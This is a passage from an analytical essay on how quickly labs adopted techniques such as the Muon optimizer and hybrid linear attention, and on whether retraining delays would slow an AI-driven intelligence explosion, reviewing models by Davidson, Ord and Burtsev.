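Moonshot had a head start because Liu and colleagues work there. Moonlight's training must have begun before the paper appeared, so Moonshot had decided to test Muon on a substantial model well before February 2025. The time from that decision to K2's release was therefore longer than the five months in the table.

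If GLM-4.5 took three to five months from design freeze to release, Zhipu settled its design between February and April 2025. That left little time to train another new base model after the Muon paper came out, so GLM-4.5 was probably the first. It also means that Zhipu, an outside laboratory, either decided to use Muon within about two months of the paper or had already started testing the 2024 version.

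DeepSeek released its first model with Muon nine months after Zhipu did. Zhipu's quick decision suggests that, by spring 2025, Muon was good enough for at least one competitor to risk a major run on it. The simplest explanation is that Zhipu had a major run coming up and DeepSeek didn't. DeepSeek would have saved little compute by using Muon only for V3.2's continued pretraining.

Another explanation is that DeepSeek wanted more evidence because V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, was a much bigger risk than Moonlight. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 would have supplied some of that evidence in July 2025. If so, early adopters shortened the validation period for later ones, and part of DeepSeek's lag was a sensible decision to let others go first.

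Three laboratories are a very small sample. Even if laboratories used a validated optimizer in their first new base only 37% of the time, all three would do so in about one sample in twenty. The sample is also biased, since it includes only laboratories known to have adopted Muon. A developer that tested Muon in 2025, preferred AdamW and never mentioned it would be missing from the table. All three are also Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, and they can learn from one another's reports.

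The later history of Muon shows that some laboratories may need more validation than others. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon on two models that combine attention with Mamba layers, with 30 billion and 72 billion weights. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, and its advantage grew with larger batches. But one set of weights in the Mamba layers trained better with AdamW, so a laboratory with that architecture couldn't simply copy Moonshot's recipe.

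The same tests went up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/65 of the compute used to pretrain V3. So in July 2026 some researchers were still testing Muon at modest scale, a year after Moonshot and Zhipu had used it in major models.

### Hybrid linear attention

If the pretraining schedule were the only obstacle to a clearly better technique, most laboratories would adopt it in the first base model they trained after it was validated, and their designs would become more alike within one or two intervals between runs. Muon has spread roughly this way, at least among developers that publish their methods. Hybrid linear attention has spread less evenly.

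Tan and colleagues tracked the attention designs in 59 releases from 14 model lines, up to September 2026. More models now use different kinds of attention in different layers, but the laboratories haven't settled on one design. Tan and colleagues also compared 11 strong open models and found a lasting role for looking up individual earlier tokens.

Some laboratories seem to have decided against linear attention when they could have used it. Zhipu, whose conversions of GLM-9B did worse on long texts, chose sparse attention for GLM-5. DeepSeek trained two new base models for V4 and used compressed attention in both. These choices suggest that laboratories disagree about the merits of linear attention, so its slow spread isn't good evidence that techniques wait for the next run.

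The survey's totals can't show whether a given model line, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi, adopted hybrid attention at the first opportunity. Release dates are also harder to interpret for hybrid attention than for Muon, because a new hybrid may have been converted from an older model, as Ring-linear was. Tan and colleagues chose the releases by judgement, didn't aim for a complete list, and mark designs that developers haven't disclosed.

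### Other causes of delay

A technique can work in small tests and still be hard to use in a large run. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, so engineers can divide a matrix among many chips and have each chip update its own part. Muon, however, needs the gradient for the whole matrix at once. *Dion* (April 2025), which proposes an alternative to Muon, examined how Muon would have worked for Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights.

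One estimate put Muon's extra computation in such a run at 0.5%, assuming no chip repeated another's work. But in Moonshot's implementation, chips repeat calculations across two of the ways Meta had divided the model, one into 8 parts and the other into 128, so the duplication could extend over 1,024 chips. *Dion* concludes that, at this scale, Muon's calculations would limit training speed even if data moved between chips instantly.

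A year later, DeepSeek reported a way to avoid much of this problem for V4. It assigns whole matrices to chips, balancing the load and giving each chip at most five matrices from outside the expert layers. Each expert has its own fairly small matrices, which helps because DeepSeek can spread them over many chips. DeepSeek accepts some remaining duplicated work in exchange for using less memory. It also sends the experts' gradients in a shorter number format, which halves the traffic between chips.

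This engineering took time, but Moonshot and Zhipu had already found workable solutions by mid-2025. The difficulty can explain why DeepSeek didn't use Muon immediately, but it explains the full 14-month delay less well. Muon also made the change easier in some ways. It stores one running average for each weight where AdamW stores two, and DeepSeek scaled Muon's updates so that it could keep its existing AdamW settings.

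New architectures need new software for serving as well as for training. V4's layers store several kinds of entries in memory, but the usual memory-management systems are designed for uniform entries. DeepSeek had to design a new storage layout and matching attention code to serve the model efficiently. Another developer that wanted to use V4's attention in a product would first have to reproduce much of this work, even if it had a pretraining run about to start.

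Hardware can delay the benefit of a technique after a laboratory has adopted it. V4 stores its expert weights in 4-bit numbers but multiplies them by 8-bit numbers. Today's chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so for now the format mainly saves memory. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could make these operations a third more efficient. When users get that gain depends on new chips rather than on DeepSeek's pretraining schedule.

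DeepSeek's caution is clearest in what it kept. It copied V3's multi-token prediction into V4 unchanged because the method had already worked. It also kept AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and some smaller components, much as Jordan recommends. Techniques can also depend on one another. K2's variant of Muon includes a safeguard against extreme values in attention, but DeepSeek could leave it out because V4's new attention allowed a simpler one. Testing Muon and the new attention separately would not have shown this.

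Laboratories don't seem to wait for a full theory before adopting a technique. With ordinary gradient descent, researchers can relate stable training to the step size and the curvature of the error. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (September 2026) points out that this account doesn't carry over directly to Muon. Its authors knew of no earlier study that had checked how the account applies to pretraining a language model with Muon. By then, several laboratories had been using Muon in their main models for more than a year.

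Secrecy affects all of these comparisons. OpenAI wouldn't discuss Astra's architecture, and closed laboratories rarely say which optimizer they use. One of them could have used Muon in a frontier model before July 2025, which would make the true adoption lag shorter than the public one. A laboratory could also have invented a similar method before 2024 and kept it private, in which case outsiders would have learned of the idea long after its first use.

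## Would retraining slow an intelligence explosion?

A software intelligence explosion depends on a loop in which AI systems find better methods, the methods produce better AI systems, and those systems find the next methods faster. The objection is that a better training method doesn't make any AI system more capable until the laboratory has trained a model with it, and in the meantime the old model does the research.

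The delay matters more as research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory spends 12 months finding better methods and then three months training a model. Training takes up a fifth of the 15-month cycle. If automated researchers find those methods ten times as fast, the cycle falls to 4.2 months, and training takes up 71% of it. New models then arrive only 3.6 times as often.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note introduced at the start, concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but wouldn't stop it. Acceleration would take about 20% longer by one of his two calculations and about three times as long by the other.

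### Spending one doubling on speed

Davidson's first calculation uses a standard economic model of innovation, in which new ideas get harder to find as a field advances. In this calculation, N is the number of times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles, so a lower N means faster acceleration. Davidson estimates that N would be about five if AI did all AI research, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

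If N is 5, each doubling takes 2^(−1/5), or 0.87, times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the second takes about 26 days and the third about 23. The times shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings adds up to a finite total:

1 / (1 − 0.87) = 7.7 months.

Davidson assumes that progress would reach some limit before software became infinitely efficient. The total is still a convenient way to compare scenarios.

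To double the pace of the whole cycle, the laboratory also has to halve its training time. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory normally uses the same amount of compute to train a more capable model. It could instead train a model as capable as its current one with half the compute, in half the time, but that uses up one doubling of efficiency. Five doublings make research twice as fast and a sixth makes training twice as fast, so N, the number of doublings needed to double the pace, rises from 5 to 6.

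The next table works out the effect for several values of N, assuming that the first doubling takes a month in every case.

| N without retraining | N with retraining | Total without (months) | Total with (months) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 19% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 71% |

With retraining, software must double one more time before the pace of progress doubles. This makes little difference if acceleration was going to be gradual anyway. In Davidson's most aggressive case, however, it raises the number of doublings needed from one to two, which makes the explosion much less abrupt.

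The calculation assumes that laboratories can keep shortening training runs, but halving the compute doesn't always halve the time. In the earlier example, a million two-second steps take at least 23 days, so faster research could shorten a 90-day run to about a quarter of its length but no further. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if laboratories can't spread training over enough chips.

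He also treats research and training as sequential. In practice they overlap, but the AI systems doing the research stay the same until the current run ends.

### A spreadsheet that starts with a 100-day run

The second calculation is a spreadsheet model of what happens after a laboratory trains the first AI system that can do all AI research. The training run took 100 days and used 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 300 times as much as Grok 3's. Algorithms are already doubling in efficiency about once a month, which Davidson puts at roughly ten times today's pace. (If algorithms now improve 3 times a year, it is closer to eight times.)

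After the run, the laboratory keeps using the same chips, half to search for better algorithms and half to continue training the model. As the algorithms improve, each day of training improves the model more, and the better model does more research. In the comparison version, every new algorithm makes the AI workforce more productive immediately, without any training.

The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinite efficiency. Davidson also ran the model with a first run of 30 days, but didn't report a result for N = 2.

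| | N = 4.3 | N = 3 | N = 2 | N = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of software, with AI labour held constant | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Total without retraining | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Total with retraining, after a 100-day run | 27 | 16 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Total with retraining, after a 30-day run | 16 | 10 | – | 3.2 |

With N = 3, retraining lengthens the explosion from five months to 16. Across all four cases, the explosion takes 3 to 3.5 times as long after a 100-day run, and 2 to 2.5 times as long after a 30-day run. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training still takes 100 days when it begins. He considers this much more plausible if runs already take a month or less.

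The note has some presentation errors. Above the 30-day results, it describes N as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. A higher N would then mean faster progress, but the times in the table rise with N, so the original definition must be correct.

The note also gives two different figures for the growth in effective training compute after 200 days in the N = 3 case. Effective training compute weights each operation by how much it achieves compared with one in the original run. The growth is 13-fold in Davidson's table, from 10²⁹ to 1.3 × 10³⁰, but 100-fold in his text.

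The rules of the model show which is right. Let C be effective training compute and R cumulative research, both set to 1 at the start. With N = 3 and time in days, the rules amount to

dR/dt = C / 60 and dC/dt = R^1.5 / 200.

In the first equation, research accumulates in proportion to the AI workforce's productivity, and would double in 60 days at the starting rate. In the second, half of the chips continue training, so repeating the original run with the original algorithms would take 200 days. The factor R^1.5 is the improvement in those algorithms.

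Solving the equations gives a C of 1.6 on day 60, about 2.6 on day 100 and 13 on day 200, which closely matches Davidson's table. C reaches 100 only around day 285, so the 100-fold figure is probably an error. The solution becomes infinite after about 15 months, close to the 16 months in the spreadsheet.

The version without retraining can use all of its chips for research, but this doesn't seem to explain the threefold difference. Davidson says that software initially doubles in 35 days in both versions, and the five-month result fits that starting speed. If research had started twice as fast, the explosion would have taken only two or three months.

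### Which starting point is more likely?

The two calculations disagree because they assume different run lengths at the start of the explosion. In the first, training gets faster along with research, so by the time the overall pace is ten times today's, a 100-day run takes ten days. In the spreadsheet, research is already about ten times as fast, but the laboratory has just finished a 100-day run. New training takes a long time to make much difference because the model already contains 100 days' worth of training.

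Davidson says the spreadsheet fits better if AI research is automated suddenly, before laboratories have shortened their training runs, and the first calculation if automation is gradual.

The largest runs stayed at about three months from GPT-4 to Grok 3, which supports the spreadsheet's starting point. But laboratories have more reason to shorten their runs when methods improve quickly. If algorithms double in efficiency every month, the formula of Sevilla and colleagues gives an optimal run length of 1/ln 2 months, or 44 days. Laboratories haven't followed that formula closely, but a 100-day run would be much more wasteful at this pace than it is today. A starting length between the spreadsheet's 30 and 100 days seems reasonable and would make the explosion take two to three and a half times as long as without retraining.

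### Starting again from random weights

Even the spreadsheet's version with retraining simulates only continued pretraining with perfect retrofits. It keeps training the original model, never starts a new pretraining run, and assumes that every new algorithm works on the original model.

According to Davidson, Ege Erdil made a version of the model in which each new system has to start from scratch. Davidson's note doesn't include the results, which appear to be unpublished.

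As a rough calculation, suppose that in the N = 3 case the laboratory wants to finish one new model by day 200, with its methods fixed when the run starts. If research and training each keep half the chips, the best day to start is day 96. By then the algorithms are 4.2 times as efficient as they were initially, but the run has only 104 days on half the chips. The new model gets 2.2 times the effective training of the original, compared with 13 times for the model that never stopped training.

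The laboratory can do much better if it moves its chips between tasks. If it uses all of them for research until day 108 and then all of them for training, the algorithms are 9.9 times as efficient when the run starts. The new model then gets about nine times the original's effective training, nearly as much as the continuously trained model. However, the original model has to do all the research before the run, and research stops during it, while the continuously trained model keeps getting better at research throughout.

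### Models that never finish training

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicts a gradual move away from separate training runs. The fictional company OpenBrain often updates its model Agent-1 by training it on new data or partly retraining it to fix weaknesses. It trains the next model, Agent-2, almost continuously with reinforcement learning on a growing collection of games, coding problems and research tasks. Each day OpenBrain starts using a new version, trained on data that the previous day's version produced.

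Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers currently adjust a model's weights in large rounds before deployment and then freeze them. This protects the model from users who might deliberately teach it bad behaviour, and from updates that make it forget its earlier training. A model that only does research inside a laboratory faces less risk from hostile users, so developers might update it more often, though forgetting would still be a problem.

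Daily updates would greatly shorten the feedback loop for post-training, but they couldn't speed up every kind of training. If a task takes a week to test, even a model updated daily couldn't learn from it until the week was over.

The updates in *AI 2027* also build on an existing base model, so adopting a new architecture would still require converting that model or starting a new training run. The scenario is therefore closest to Davidson's spreadsheet, in which a laboratory keeps improving one model and never discards its earlier training.

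### When the cycle can't get any shorter

In both of Davidson's calculations, software efficiency can reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how much this result depends on the time each cycle takes, which Ord calls the generation time.

If every cycle takes at least a day, a laboratory can complete at most 365 in a year. Each cycle adds a finite improvement, so the total is finite, however large the individual improvements are. Infinite growth by a fixed date requires infinitely many cycles before that date, so the cycles must shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length stays finite. Cycles of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year, whereas the total length of cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit.

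Davidson's first calculation meets this condition because training time keeps halving. The spreadsheet has no separate cycles, since any improvement from training affects research immediately. A minimum time for training and testing a model would prevent infinite growth in both the calculation and the spreadsheet.

Ord thinks a minimum cycle length is likely. He expects growth to speed up while automation shortens the cycles, settle into a fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and then level off as the remaining improvements run out.

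This limit could still allow very fast progress. If each cycle took 23 days, the minimum in the earlier example, and doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise about 60,000-fold in a year, provided improvements didn't run out. Ord points out that even if automation only made AI progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances.

### A model with the delay built in

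Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, uses an equation in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) in which AI capability affects research only after a delay, τ. The delay covers everything between an improvement in capability and its effect on later research, including training. Burtsev sets it at six months in his main scenarios.

In his model, a single number determines whether an improvement leads to larger improvements or fades away:

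ℛ = χa / σ.

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and the hardening rate σ is how quickly research becomes more difficult. If ℛ is above 1, improvements build on one another. The delay doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer training run can't by itself turn a self-amplifying process into one that fades. Davidson reached the same conclusion in a different way.

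The delay does limit the speed. However fast research becomes, a small lead can't grow faster than

ln ℛ / τ.

With an ℛ of 2 and a delay of six months, the lead can at most double every six months. Cutting the delay to three months would let it double every three months.

The delay matters more when research is faster. In Burtsev's equation, with an ℛ of 1.5 and research at his model's starting pace, a small lead grows at 4.2% a year without a delay and 3.9% with a six-month delay. If research were 120 times as fast, the lead would double every seven weeks without the delay but only about once a year with it. In Davidson's first calculation, too, retraining matters little when acceleration is gradual and a great deal when it is extreme.

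Burtsev's scenarios also show that a delay doesn't guarantee a warning period of the same length. He marks two points on his scale of capability to represent artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Without feedback from AI to research, the transition between them takes 72 years. In his scenario with the strongest feedback, it takes 0.45 years, less than one six-month delay. Some improvements made before the AGI point take effect only after it, and they then speed up progress.

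In Burtsev's scenarios, a shorter delay doesn't always go with a faster transition from AGI to superintelligence. Closed laboratories have a delay of 0.3 years and take 6.1 years to make the transition. An open group of laboratories has a delay of 0.5 years but takes only 2.8 years, because its members share more of their improvements. The scenarios also differ in research effort, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. Burtsev chose the values to illustrate how the model behaves, and says they aren't forecasts.

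### How post-training and retrofits change the estimates

A laboratory can make some improvements without pretraining a new model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes three ways for AI to improve itself: better code and designs, better data, and groups of AI systems that divide up the work. A new architecture is an example of the first and usually needs pretraining. Better data can often be used in post-training, and reorganising a group of agents may need no training at all.

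Davidson's comparison case, without retraining, represents the fastest kind of improvement. His version with retraining excludes gains from post-training and more efficient inference, which he says could allow a very fast intelligence explosion even if pretraining stayed slow.

The spreadsheet's equations can be adapted to include some of these gains. Suppose a share ρ of algorithmic progress, again measured on a logarithmic scale, improves the AI workforce immediately, and the rest does so only through further training. For N = 3 and a 100-day first run, the results are as follows.

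| Share that applies at once (ρ) | Time to infinite efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 months |
| 0.5 | 10 months |
| 0.9 | 4 months |

If half of all progress can skip retraining, the explosion takes a third less time than if none can. If nine-tenths can, most of the delay disappears. These figures are rough because the equations assume that progress that skips retraining takes effect immediately, although post-training can take weeks. They also assume that the remaining progress is added by training one model continuously, so a laboratory that had to start from scratch would be slower.

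Retrofits that reduce the compute needed to run a model are especially valuable when AIs do the research. If a new form of attention halves that compute, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. DeepSeek and Zhipu got this kind of saving from sparse attention without repeating pretraining. A laboratory with automated researchers could use the saving for research as soon as the converted model was ready, without waiting for a public release.

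Retrofitting a technique that makes pretraining more efficient would add much less, because the technique comes too late for the original run. It could still speed up the continued training in Davidson's spreadsheet if the existing model can use it.

The fastest loops may also run out of improvements first. Ord gives the example of an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. Each cycle could take seconds, but he expects the gains to stop quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Post-training can go further, but how much it can improve a fixed base model is still disputed. A laboratory might therefore progress very quickly for a few weeks and then have to wait for a new base model.

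Burtsev's model allows for this kind of stop-and-start progress. As researchers use up the improvements available within one approach, σ rises and ℛ eventually falls below 1. A new architecture or training method can make more improvements possible and push ℛ back above 1. If it needs a new pretraining run, researchers have to wait for that run when faster methods can add the least improvement.

Outsiders can't yet tell which of these loops would determine the pace, because laboratories rarely publish how long their cycles take. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their current generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
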